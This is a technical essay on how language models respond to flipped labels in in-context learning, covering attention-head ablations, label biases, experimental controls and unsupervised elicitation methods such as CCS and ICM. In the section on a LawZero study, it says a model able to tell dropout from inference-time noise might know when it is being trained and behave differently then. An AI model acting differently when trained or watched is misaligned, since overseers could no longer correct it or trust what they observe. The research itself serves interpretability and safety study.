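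With ordinary labels and eight demonstrations, ablating the top 3% of task-recognition heads in Llama 3 8B cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating the top 3% of task-learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels.

With flipped labels, ablating the task-learning heads raised accuracy, while ablating the task-recognition heads reduced it to nearly zero. The rise suggests that the task-learning heads were helping to produce the flipped answers. Flipped labels help distinguish these heads from heads that carry only the prior. Both would favour the right label when the demonstrations are correct, but removing a head that carries only the prior should lower accuracy when the labels are flipped.

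Yang and colleagues expected a model without task-learning heads to guess at random among the labels. If flipped demonstrations had pushed the model's accuracy below chance, guessing alone would raise it, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show that the model went back to its natural answers.

The fall to near zero could also mislead anyone looking only at accuracy, because a model that no longer answers with the allowed labels scores as low as one that follows the flip perfectly. Researchers who ablate parts of a model need to report how often it gives each label and how often it gives neither.

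Yang and colleagues also found that induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, mostly help with task recognition. That seems to conflict with Halawi and colleagues' finding that five heads in GPT-J, which they called "false induction heads", strongly favoured the flipped label over the true one. But the two studies chose their heads differently. Yang and colleagues counted attention to all the labels in the prompt, whereas the GPT-J heads attended mainly to labels from the matching class. That makes the GPT-J heads more like the readers in the lookup circuit.

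### Heads that reproduce false answers can be useful

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, give a reason for caution about trying to make a model more truthful by removing a few heads that copy false labels. They showed models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asked for 3+3. A model that follows the pattern answers 7.

After 16 examples of off-by-one addition, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 followed the pattern 86% of the time. The researchers then replaced the outputs of six attention heads with those from a prompt whose examples were correct, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

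The model couldn't look up an old answer here, because 7 is not among the examples. Ye and colleagues propose that the model first works out the ordinary sum and these heads then add one. The replacement outputs came from a run in which the model was about to give the ordinary answer, so they may have helped restore that answer. But the researchers also added the outputs of the six heads, plus three weaker ones, to a run where the prompt only asked the model to repeat a number. This pushed the model towards the next number, which suggests that the heads carry the instruction to add one rather than any particular sum.

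If the proposal is right, the model still works out the true answer while giving a false one. That would be closer to "knowing" the answer than the early readouts in GPT-J are. The proposal may not hold for flipped film reviews, where a model can look up "negative" without first working out "positive".

The six heads also help with tasks where the unusual answer is the right one. Replacing their outputs in the same way sharply lowered the model's accuracy on a cipher that shifts each letter by two places, on multiple-choice questions where every answer moves along by one letter, and on addition in base 8, where 25+16 is 43. The model was already poor at base 8. When the base-8 answer differed from the ordinary one, it adjusted the right digits only about 15% of the time, and it never did so after the heads' outputs were replaced.

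The five heads in GPT-J may be just as useful, even though ablating them reduced accuracy only slightly with correct labels. The model's prior already favours the right answer on those prompts, so it could lose much of its ability to learn new rules and still score well. Testing the ablated model on neutral labels would show how much of that ability it had lost.

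## What besides belief can make a model resist or follow flipped labels?

A model may still label "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as "true" after a prompt that marks true statements "false" and false ones "true". It may do so because it is relying on what it learned about Australia in training, because it failed to learn the swap, or because it tends to answer "true" whatever the statement. Researchers can test for the last two causes by changing one part of the prompt at a time.

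### Failure to learn from the examples

A model that ignores its demonstrations will always look resistant. For example, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, a 2026 Princeton study, tested Qwen3-VL models on simple questions about abstract shapes, with 32 demonstrations whose answers were shuffled. The 235-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 81.1% without demonstrations to 57.5% with them, while the 2-billion-parameter model's barely changed, going from 63.7% to 63.4%. The smaller model seemed much more resistant to wrong answers, although it was worse at the task without demonstrations.

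Neutral labels are the usual control, but a low score on them is hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues found that Flan-PaLM scored close to 0% on most datasets with one neutral example per class, but not with two or more. They suggest that the low scores occurred because the model wasn't answering with either label. The accuracy of their smallest InstructGPT models fell by up to 36 points when the examples and the test reviews came from different collections. It's therefore best to use the same reviews for the neutral and flipped prompts, and to count invalid answers separately.

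### Favoured words and positions

A model may also lean towards one label whatever the review says. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, and words that were common in its training data. After three positive reviews and then one negative, a version with 2.7 billion parameters answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. Choosing examples at random doesn't prevent this, because eight reviews drawn from a balanced dataset will include four of each label only about 27% of the time.

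Zhao and colleagues measured the bias by replacing the test review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%, but after one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%, a margin of 0.48. Their correction, contextual calibration, in effect subtracts this margin from the model's answer to each review. A review scored as 60% positive would then count as slightly negative. The bias depends on the demonstrations, so researchers need to measure it separately for the correct and flipped prompts.

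The half-sum can be misleading if it isn't corrected for a model's preference for one label. Suppose a model leans towards the natural answer by 1 on every review, and also favours "positive" by 0.48. The half-sum is then 1.48 for positive reviews and 0.52 for negative ones, so the model looks almost three times as resistant on positive reviews. Averaging over equal numbers of positive and negative reviews removes the error, but comparisons between individual reviews are still distorted.

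A bias towards the last or most frequent label causes less trouble here, because flipping the labels also reverses the bias. If the influences on the model's answer are additive, the bias cancels out of the half-sum and instead distorts the estimate of what the model learned from the demonstrations.

Some biases are so strong that the review has little effect on the model's answer. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on 20 pairs of label words. When the prompt contained eight correctly labelled film reviews in alternating order, four of the models answered "positive" 88 to 91% of the time. Three of those four were 48 to 52% accurate at every prompt length of four or more examples.

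A score near 50% with flipped labels may come from a model that gives almost every review the same label. Krishna Kumar's result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short film reviews could be an example. Counting how often the model chose each label would show whether this happened.

Calibration sometimes helps when a model is stuck on one label. Guo and Yuan tried it on 45 such combinations of model and label pair. Contextual calibration repaired 16. Batch calibration, which subtracts the average margin over all test items, restored the balance between labels in all 45 and the accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the corrected margins contained no information about the test item. Batch calibration forces the average margin to zero, so it makes most sense when the test set has equal numbers of each class.

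A model can strongly favor one label even when both are neutral. With "circle" and "square" as labels and eight examples, all five models answered "circle" almost every time. A researcher who used only this pair might conclude that the models couldn't learn a new mapping, although all five did well with "strong" and "weak". That pair may not be neutral for film reviews, though, since "strong" can be praise. Using several pairs, and swapping which word goes with which class, would make the control more reliable.

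It's hard to choose unbiased label words in advance. When one word in a pair was much more common than the other, Guo and Yuan found that models favoured the common word in only 7 of 14 cases. A model's bias before it saw any demonstrations was a better predictor, matching its later bias in 33 of 45 cases. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies another bias, related to the number of tokens in a label. Using labels of equal length is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, since Guo and Yuan also saw models get stuck with pairs of equal length.

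### A conflicting instruction

Krishna Kumar's flipped prompts kept the ordinary instruction to classify the sentiment. A model might follow that instruction even if it had fully learned the swap. Removing the instruction would show how much of the resistance it caused.

Adding a sentence that supports the prior may not have much effect. The Princeton researchers asked Qwen3-VL 32B to count the legs of animals in pictures, many of which they had edited to show an unusual number. When they added a line such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" to the prompt, accuracy fell from 33.0% to 28.9% without demonstrations and from 53.7% to 51.0% with 16. A direct instruction might have more effect than a statement of fact like this one.

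Instructions can also help models follow flipped labels, as some used by Kossen and colleagues did. But models don't always obey instructions. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) describes small models that gave the standard answer to a familiar task even when instructed to do something else. In one task from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the prompt included an instruction to break a repeating pattern, and all the models did poorly. So if a model resists flipped labels when the prompt includes an instruction, the instruction isn't necessarily the cause. A fair test would compare prompts with the ordinary instruction, with no instruction, and with an instruction that explains the swap.

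### Word association instead of knowledge

Individual words in a review can push a model toward a label even if the model has missed the review's point. "They promised a brilliant, moving film and delivered neither" is a complaint that contains two words of praise. If a flipped prompt labels complaints "positive" and the model still answers "negative", those two words can't explain its resistance. If it answers "positive", we can't tell whether it followed the flipped labels or the words of praise.

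Factual statements have the same problem. "Canberra", "capital" and "Australia" often appear together, so a model might favour "true" without using the fact. "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" has almost the same words but is false, so a model that uses the fact should reverse its natural answer. Synonyms can also serve as a check. If the resistance disappears when the statement becomes "Australia's seat of government is Canberra", it probably depended on the familiar phrase.

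Researchers can also remove the evidence the model should use. The Princeton researchers asked Qwen3-VL 32B which way an object was facing, but replaced the picture with a caption that only named the object, such as "A girl carrying an umbrella". When the caption replaced an ordinary picture, the model still chose the right direction 42.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing among the six options. When it replaced an edited picture in which the object faced up or down, the model was right only 2.7% of the time. With the pictures, it scored 93.3% on the ordinary ones and 45.9% on the edited ones.

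Some of the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures could therefore come from expecting objects to face the usual way. The test can't show whether the model had a separate expectation for each object, because the directions in the edited pictures were all rare for any object.

Blocking parts of the image gave more direct evidence that such expectations cause mistakes. When the model was given no demonstrations, blocking the parts it associated with the animal's identity raised its accuracy at counting legs from 32.1% to 46.3%. Blocking the same amount at random lowered it to 28.2%. A similar test with flipped labels could delete the sentence that determines whether a review is positive. If the model's resistance didn't change, it probably wasn't relying on that sentence.

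### Mistakes learned from people

Models learn from text written by people, so they can learn common mistakes. Suppose a model has learned the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. It would resist a prompt that correctly marked this statement false, and readily follow one that marked it true. Its half-sum, measured in favour of the true answer, would be negative.

A test that uses only facts like Australia's capital can't detect this problem, because common belief and the truth agree. It also needs statements that many people get wrong and for which there is good independent evidence. Famous myths may be too easy, since a model's training data probably includes many articles debunking them.

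If a model resists correct labels on such statements, its resistance may still show what it believes, but it would be a poor guide to the facts. This is a particular problem for people trying to learn something new from a model, because they can't check its answers. Methods that try to elicit knowledge without correct labels have the same problem.

### Following the labels without changing a belief

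When a model follows flipped labels, it may simply be taking "negative" to mean "positive" in that prompt. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) showed how readily a model can adopt a new meaning. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, then asked it to complete a sentence. For example, if "letter" meant "mouse", the model should complete a sentence about a cat chasing a tiny gray animal with "letter". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word from 18% to 2%.

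The model had presumably changed the name of the thing being chased, rather than come to believe that cats chase letters. Flipped demonstrations might work the same way, but they normally lack an explicit definition. When Goworek and Dubossarsky left out the definition and showed only one sentence using the word in its new sense, the model didn't adopt the new meaning. Many consistent examples might have more effect.

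A model may also follow flipped labels because it is continuing a pattern in the prompt. Liu labelled descriptions of cats and dogs with five nonsense words, assigned without any rule. Four models then gave those words a combined 42 to 67% of the probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2% even when it was the right answer. The models had learned what sort of word came next, even though the labels contained no rule they could have believed.

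Liu also used the logit lens to examine the layers of Llama-3.2-1B after giving it eight demonstrations, all labelled "cat". The model preferred "dog" for nearly 100% of dog descriptions in layers 9 to 11, but for none by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model works out the right answer and then overrides it. This is limited evidence that the model's answer can change without its belief changing, because the figures cover only dog descriptions. A bias towards "dog" for every description in those middle layers would produce the same result. The demonstrations also shared one label, so the result may not apply to flipped labels.

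Researchers can test whether only the label has changed by asking about the same review in different words, such as "Would this reviewer recommend the film?" If the model labels a positive review "negative" but answers "yes", it has probably kept its original judgement. A "no" would be harder to interpret, because the examples might have changed how the model judges the review, or the model might be applying the flip to the second question too.

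Demonstrations can also change an answer by making a model use a different ability it already has, which is how *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* explains its main result. A model shown a picture of a peacock with three legs may say it has two, because peacocks normally do. The researchers gave models correctly labelled examples of ordinary and edited pictures in five tasks, including counting legs and naming colours. The table shows how much accuracy changed with 16 demonstrations.

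| Model | Edited pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | +15.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | +27.2 points | +2.9 points |

The probability of the right answer followed the same pattern in Qwen3-VL 32B and Gemma 4 31B. The demonstrations probably led the models to use the picture instead of relying on what is normal, presumably without erasing what they had learned about how many legs a peacock has. If the demonstrations had only taught the answer format, the models should have improved on both kinds of picture.

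The demonstrations didn't reliably help the model count 8 to 16 shapes, a task it was bad at. This supports the idea that they brought out an existing ability. But they also made both Qwen models six to seven points worse at counting legs in ordinary pictures.

### Choosing the controls

No single control covers all these explanations, but several can share the same set of test items.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Control |
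|---|---|---|
| Poor learning | The model also does badly with neutral labels | Try several neutral pairs on the same items |
| Label or position bias | One label dominates in both classes | Count each label, vary the order and calibrate |
| Conflicting instruction | Resistance falls without the instruction | Remove it, or explain the swap |
| Word association | Resistance depends on the wording | Use synonyms, negation and misleading words |
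| Common human error | The model resists correct labels on myths | Include myths with well-established answers |
| Redefined label | Only answers that use the label change | Ask for the same judgement in other words |
| Playing along | The model copies labels even when they follow no rule | Try labels that follow no rule |

### What one score can establish

A model that always gives the same answer gets 50% on a balanced test set scored against the true labels. If a model scores well above that under flipped labels, its answers depend on the test items and mostly match the natural labels. The score can't show whether the cause is knowledge, word association or an instruction, or even whether the model used the demonstrations.

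If a model scores above 50% without demonstrations and well below 50% with flipped labels, it can distinguish the classes and apply the swap, but it may not believe any of the labels it gives. A score close to 50% is the least informative because many different models could produce it.

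## Has a flipped-label test revealed knowledge that a direct question missed?

Most researchers who flip labels are testing whether a model can set its prior aside, so they count it as a failure when the model sticks to that prior. In both their study of model size and their paper on symbol tuning, Wei and colleagues expect a perfect model to follow the flipped labels every time. In their dropout experiment, Fornasiere and colleagues instead took a model's trouble with false names as a sign that it already had some knowledge of the true ones.

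The researchers work at LawZero, a non-profit AI safety organisation. They released the study in April 2026, with four models, and a revised version in October, with eight. They wanted to know whether a model can tell which of two random disturbances, dropout or Gaussian noise, has affected its activations. Developers mostly use dropout during training, and sometimes add Gaussian noise when running a finished model. A model that could tell them apart might have a clue about whether it was being trained, and could behave differently when it was.

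This is a good test case for hidden knowledge because the researchers know the right answer and the prompt's wording doesn't reveal it. According to the models' technical reports, their training included neither disturbance, so they could have learned the words only from text.

### Two kinds of disturbance

At each token, the attention and MLP parts of every layer produce a long list of numbers. Dropout at rate p sets each number to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p, which keeps the average the same. With p = 0.5, the list 2, −1, 4, 3 might become 4, 0, 8, 0. Gaussian noise adds a separate random amount to each number, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The same list might become 2.3, −1.2, 4.1, 2.6.

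Dropout changes a number x by a random amount with variance x²p/(1 − p), so it disturbs large numbers most and leaves zeros unchanged. Noise has the same variance, σ², for every number. A model could in principle use this difference to tell the two apart, but the study doesn't establish what the models used.

Fornasiere and colleagues applied one of the disturbances to every token of a sentence from a Wikipedia article, in every layer, and left the rest of the prompt alone. To find suitable strengths, they first showed each model two sentences, disturbed one, and asked which one had been disturbed. Every model was at least about 80% accurate once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%.

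The weakest strength they then used was the last before accuracy on this question moved away from 50%. The strongest was the last at which the model got at least 95% of simple comprehension questions right. For Qwen3-32B, this gave dropout rates from 18% to 54% and noise with a σ of 0.10 to 0.22. They divided each range into 11 strengths, giving 121 combinations of dropout and noise.

### What the direct question found

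For the direct question, the researchers showed the model one disturbed sentence and asked whether the disturbance was dropout or noise. They shuffled the order of the two options and took the most likely next token as the answer, so the model could not reason before answering.

Fornasiere and colleagues give these figures for Qwen3-32B in the April version.

| | Weakest disturbance | Strongest disturbance |
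|---|---|---|
| Dropout sentences that the model called "dropout" | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| Noise sentences that the model called "noise" | 4.3% | 15.5% |

The model answered "dropout" almost regardless of what had happened. With equal numbers of each kind of sentence, its overall accuracy was about 50% at the weakest strengths and 57% at the strongest. Someone who looked only at those figures might well conclude that the model knew almost nothing.

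But a fixed preference for "dropout" can't explain why both rows rise. Stronger dropout made the model more likely to answer "dropout", and stronger noise made it more likely to answer "noise". The researchers then asked the same question using the rough synonyms "masking" and "jitter". The model had almost no preference between these words, and it identified noise at the strongest setting 89.6% of the time.

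They also tried about 50 other pairs of names, including X/Y, rotation/permutation, vanilla/chocolate and Jedi/Sith. No unrelated pair produced the same double rise, so the disturbances weren't simply pushing the model towards one option or the other. In the October version, Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern as Qwen3-32B, but the other six models did not convincingly show it.

### Teaching the model the wrong names

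Next, the researchers taught the model the names with one to nine pairs of examples. Each pair had one sentence with dropout and one with noise, in random order, each labeled with its name. In the flipped version, the two names were swapped. The model then had to name the disturbance in a new sentence, and the researchers scored its answer according to the naming used in the examples.

If the model learned the correct and flipped labels equally well, the labels would be arbitrary names for a new signal. The correct examples were probably refining an understanding it already had if it learned the flipped labels less well. The comparison with the Stroop test rests on this reasoning, although here interference can show up only as mistakes, not as slower responses.

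Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B both learned less well from flipped names. After one pair of examples, Qwen3-32B averaged 59.9% accuracy with correct names and 55.4% with flipped ones across the 121 combinations in the April data. The gap remained after more examples had stopped improving its accuracy.

The model's bias toward the word "dropout" can't explain this gap on its own. A model that always answered "dropout" would score 50% with either set of names, so the gap would be zero.

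The average also combines two different situations. When the noise was strongest and the dropout weakest, the model scored 75.3% with correct names and 71.0% with flipped ones. It could probably tell those sentences apart by how badly disturbed they were, and attach either name to the more disturbed one. When both disturbances were strongest, it scored 61.1% with correct names and 45.6% with flipped ones. A score below 50% means it gave the true name more often than the false one, even though its only two examples used the false names.

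### Would any pair of names do this?

A gap could also come from an accidental link between a word and a disturbance. To check, the researchers repeated the comparison with other names. For a pair of names X and Y, they took the accuracy when X meant dropout and Y meant noise, and subtracted the accuracy when the meanings were swapped. A model with no prior about X and Y should have a gap of about zero.

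These are the gaps for Qwen3-32B after one pair of examples, calculated from the April data.

| Names (dropout/noise) | Average gap (points) | Lowest and highest gap | Average gap at the strongest dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout/noise | +4.5 | −4.4 to +20.9 | +15.4 |
| Masking/jitter | +9.0 | −2.9 to +26.9 | +18.0 |
| X/Y | −0.4 | −7.8 to +6.9 | +3.0 |
| Rotation/permutation | +3.6 | −9.8 to +15.9 | +6.2 |

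The result looks convincing when compared with the X/Y labels, but the average gap for the real names is less than one point larger than the gap for "rotation" and "permutation". Neither of those words is the right name for dropout, so there was no right answer for the model to know. Fornasiere and colleagues explain in an online overview of the study that the model learned better when the stronger disturbance was called "permutation", whichever kind of disturbance it was. Ordinary words evidently have associations that can produce a gap of this size.

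The last column is better evidence for a prior, because at the strongest dropout the gap for the real names was more than twice the gap for rotation/permutation. I would be cautious about a column picked after seeing the results, but a prior about dropout should show most clearly where the dropout is easiest to detect. The large gap for masking/jitter also supports a prior, because an accidental link with the word "dropout" wouldn't apply to "masking".

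The April data on the other three models show that the gap can be misleading without such checks. Qwen3-14B's average gap was almost zero, but individual combinations ranged from −22.1 to +17.4. It learned better when the stronger disturbance was called "noise". Olmo3.1-32B learned better when the stronger one was called "dropout", and its average gap was −3.5. Neither pattern shows that the model knew which disturbance was which.

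Llama3.1-8B had a negative gap in all 121 combinations, averaging −5.9. This does not show that the model believed the false names. A real belief about the disturbances should show more clearly as they get stronger, but the gap moved closer to zero, from −8.1 when both were at their weakest to −5.1 when both were at their strongest. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that one pair of examples may be too few for some models to learn from. That could explain a gap near zero, but not one that is always negative.

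### Did the flipped names reveal anything new?

For Qwen3-32B, the gap and the direct question can go on the same scale. Let c be the percentage of true names the model gives after correct examples, and f the percentage it gives after flipped ones. Its score on the flipped version is 100 − f, so:

gap = c − (100 − f) = c + f − 100

The average of c and f is therefore 50 plus half the gap, which is the half-sum again in percentages instead of log-odds. With both disturbances at their strongest, the gap was 15.5 points, so the model gave the true name 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 57.4% on the direct question at the same strengths.

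The flipped-label test revealed about as much of what Qwen3-32B knew as the direct question did, and less than the direct question reworded with better synonyms. With the reworded question, the model's accuracy on "masking" started near 50% and rose, and it identified "jitter" 89.6% of the time, for an overall accuracy of roughly 70% or more. The flipped-label test with the same synonyms gave only 58.4%.

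Gemma4-31B is the one possible exception. It had not convincingly told the disturbances apart when asked directly, but the October version reports a weak sign of a prior. The researchers describe this finding cautiously, and the size of the effect is hard to judge because the detailed results are heatmaps without an average. They also tried only one pair of synonyms when asking Gemma directly, and another wording might have revealed the same prior.

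### A general procedure

The same comparison could work for other kinds of knowledge. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can tell apart the letters of two obscure Victorian sisters, Clara and Edith. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. They ask the model directly who wrote each letter. It answers "Clara" for 97% of Clara's letters and 93% of Edith's, so its overall accuracy is 52%.
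2. They show it four pairs of letters with the correct names, then the same letters in the same order with the names swapped. It scores 70% on new letters in the first case and 58% in the second, a gap of 12 points.
3. They repeat this with nine unrelated pairs of names, such as Martha/Helen and red/blue. The gaps fall between −5 and +5.
4. They compare the real gap with the whole spread of control gaps.

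By the formula above, the model gave the true name 56% of the time across the two versions and 52% of the time when asked directly. In this invented case, the examples brought out a little knowledge that the model's preference for "Clara" had mostly hidden.

Step 4 uses the spread because subtracting a single control gap would make little sense. The choice of Martha rather than Helen as the right name for Clara is arbitrary, so a control gap of +5 could as easily have been −5. If the real names were nothing special, each of the ten pairs would be equally likely to have the largest gap, and that gap would be equally likely to go either way, so the real names would have the largest gap in the right direction one time in 20.

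The April data include full figures for only two unrelated pairs, so by this rule the dropout/noise result would occur by chance one time in six. Masking/jitter also had a larger gap than both unrelated pairs, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the two real pairs aren't fully independent evidence because their meanings are similar. Running the flipped comparison on all of the study's 50 or so pairs would give a much firmer answer.

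The rule works only if the control names resemble the real ones. X and Y are an easy control because they have few associations that could produce a gap. Other Victorian women's names would be a harder and fairer control for the sisters' letters. The researchers should choose these names before seeing any results, since a pair chosen afterwards could make almost any gap look large or small.

### How far to trust the gap

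Like the half-sum, the gap shrinks towards zero when a model learns the examples very well. If the model ignores the examples, the gap shows only what a direct question would have shown. Llama3.1-8B seems to have come close to ignoring them, since it gave the true name about 47% of the time whichever names the examples used. Varying the number of examples, as Fornasiere and colleagues did, helps to detect both problems.

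Detecting small gaps also takes a lot of data. Each accuracy in the study comes from at least 1,000 trials and has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. If the trials are independent, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of up to 2.2 points, so a four-point gap in a single combination could easily be chance. Averages over 121 combinations are much less noisy, but the clearest results come from only two of the eight models, both from the Qwen family.

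Even Qwen3-32B followed the false names slightly more than half the time. A single answer after flipped examples is therefore weak evidence of what it knew beforehand, and only the comparison with its answers after correct examples is informative.

Even a reliable gap only describes the set of items as a whole. The 12 points in the invented example could come from a slight leaning on every letter, or from firm knowledge of 12 letters in every 100 and no knowledge of the rest. To find out who wrote one particular letter, a researcher would need to compare the model's probabilities for that letter under both sets of names, over many different choices and orders of examples. Fornasiere and colleagues didn't need this comparison because they already knew which disturbance they had applied to each sentence.

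## Can methods that elicit knowledge without labels use this resistance?

Flipping the labels in a prompt requires knowing which labels are right, so it isn't possible for questions that nobody can answer. Unsupervised elicitation methods try to do without correct labels by searching for a set of answers that fit together.

A set of wrong answers can be as consistent as a set of right ones. Suppose a method sorts a thousand statements into two groups and always puts a statement and its negation in different groups. It could separate the true statements from the false ones perfectly and still not show which group is which. Similarly, a correctly labeled prompt and its flipped version group the examples identically and differ only in which label each group gets. Resistance to flipped labels is a preference for one of those two labelings, so it might give these methods a way to tell which group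 is true.

### A probe that can point either way

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS trains a truth probe without labels. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", it runs two texts through the model, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and records the activations. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

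The probe turns the activations into a probability that each text is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement would also make this term small, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero.

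Suppose the probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85, so it classifies "cats are mammals" as true. If the two probabilities were swapped, the answer would be 0.15, and the probe would classify the statement as false. The loss would still be 0.05, so it doesn't favour either answer.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge this. They scored each probe with both assignments of true and false and reported the higher accuracy, which averaged 71.2% over five models. The models' own answers, after calibration, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Choosing the better assignment requires very little information from the correct labels, but that information isn't available for questions nobody can answer.

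They also suggest using logic to determine which group contains the true statements. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group the probe puts this combined statement in must be the false one. This should work in principle if the model handles "and" correctly, but they did not use it in their main tests.

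One of their experiments resembles a flipped-label test. They started the prompt with a series of absurd answers, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model was 82.1% accurate without the absurd answers and 83.8% accurate with them.

This is only tentative evidence that knowledge survives under false answers. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the effect may have come from the prefix being odd rather than false. The probe was also robust only in UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. In the decoder, which generates the answer, the probe's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

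### Searching for labels that predict each other

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) works with prompts instead of activations, which lets the model's prior influence the result. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used it to label claims "True" or "False" with a base model. A set of labels gets this score:

U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − number of inconsistencies

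Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. The sum is the mutual predictability, which is high when the model can predict each label when given all the other labeled claims as demonstrations. The weight α is usually between 20 and 50.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It labels a few claims at random, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most likely, using the claims labelled so far as demonstrations.
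3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the permitted combinations and keeps the one with the best score.
4. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount Δ, it accepts the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and drops over time.

The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the first step, and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps. It can also return to a claim and relabel it, so early mistakes needn't be permanent.

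A search can score well on mutual predictability by giving every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues include the consistency rule to prevent this. When they removed the rule on a task about the helpfulness of chatbot replies, the search almost always ended with the same label on every claim.

They mention the possibility that every label comes out inverted only briefly, in an appendix. Their example uses two claims that the model should label alike: that honesty is more harmless than lying, and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. They note that "True" for both is more likely than "False" for both, but don't discuss it further.

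### How the prior could break the tie

The earlier split of a model's margin into a prior, B, and the pull of the demonstrations, D, gives a likely explanation. The demonstrations here are all the other labelled claims. The margin for each label is D + B if every label is natural and D − B if every label is inverted, so the natural labelling scores higher if B is positive on the whole.

Here are four claims with invented values of B, and D = 2 for each.

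| Claim | Natural label | B | Margin if all labels are natural | Margin if all are inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | True | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | False | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Whales are mammals | True | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Whales are fish | False | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| *Total* | | 4.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |

ICM adds up log probabilities rather than margins, but the natural labels still score higher, at −0.21 against −1.30 for the inverted ones. A labelling that is right about Australia and wrong about whales does much worse than either, because its demonstrations contradict one another. Its total margin is −3.7 if each claim supplies a third of the pull on the others.

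The gap between the two totals is twice the sum of the Bs, so it grows with the number of claims and can be large even when the model has little knowledge about each one. With 2,560 claims, the size of one training set in the ICM study, an average B of 0.05 would produce a gap of 256.

Strong demonstrations shrink this advantage because log probabilities level off near zero. If D were 8 instead of 2, the model would give the natural labels a probability of about 99.99% and the inverted ones about 99.9%, and the two scores would be −0.0005 and −0.004. If a model learns flipped labels easily, as larger models often do, the two labellings would get nearly the same final score.

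The prior may therefore affect the search most at the start. When the prompt contains only a few random labels, the demonstrations mostly cancel out, so B determines the first labels that ICM adds. Those labels become demonstrations and push the labels of later claims in the same direction. By the time D is large, the search has usually settled on a direction.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) study a slightly different score that would keep the prior's influence, because it conditions each label only on the labels before it. The first label then has no demonstrations, so its log probability is exactly B higher if it is natural than if it is flipped, however strong the demonstrations become later.

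Qiu and colleagues also conclude that the supervision in such methods comes from pretraining. They prove a lower bound on accuracy for methods that combine some correct labels with a preference for coherent answers. The bound is best when the model's prior is closest to the distribution that produced the real answers. This supports the idea that the prior picks out the right labelling, but it also means the guarantee weakens where the prior is wrong.

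### Do ICM's results fit this explanation?

The table compares Wen and colleagues' results for CCS, ICM, and training or prompting with labels from outside the model. The CCS figures use the better of the two directions.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these solutions to school maths problems correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Are these answers true or common misconceptions? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
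| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

On Alpaca, each outside label came from one human annotator, and annotators make mistakes. On the blog posts, five people who tried the task were right only 60% of the time, so ICM elicited something the model could not have learned from human labels.

The maths task provides little evidence about whether the prior breaks the tie, because the task's consistency rule can break it without the prior. Under that rule, if three solutions to a problem give three different answers, at most one can be right. Inverting "True, False, False" would label two of them true, which the rule forbids.

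Alpaca and the blog posts are better tests. Their rule requires only that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" get opposite labels, so it treats a labelling and its inverse alike. If nothing else favoured one over the other, about half the runs on the blog posts should have ended near 20% accuracy. The reported spread was only 0.4 points, so something consistently favoured the natural labels, and the prior is the obvious candidate.

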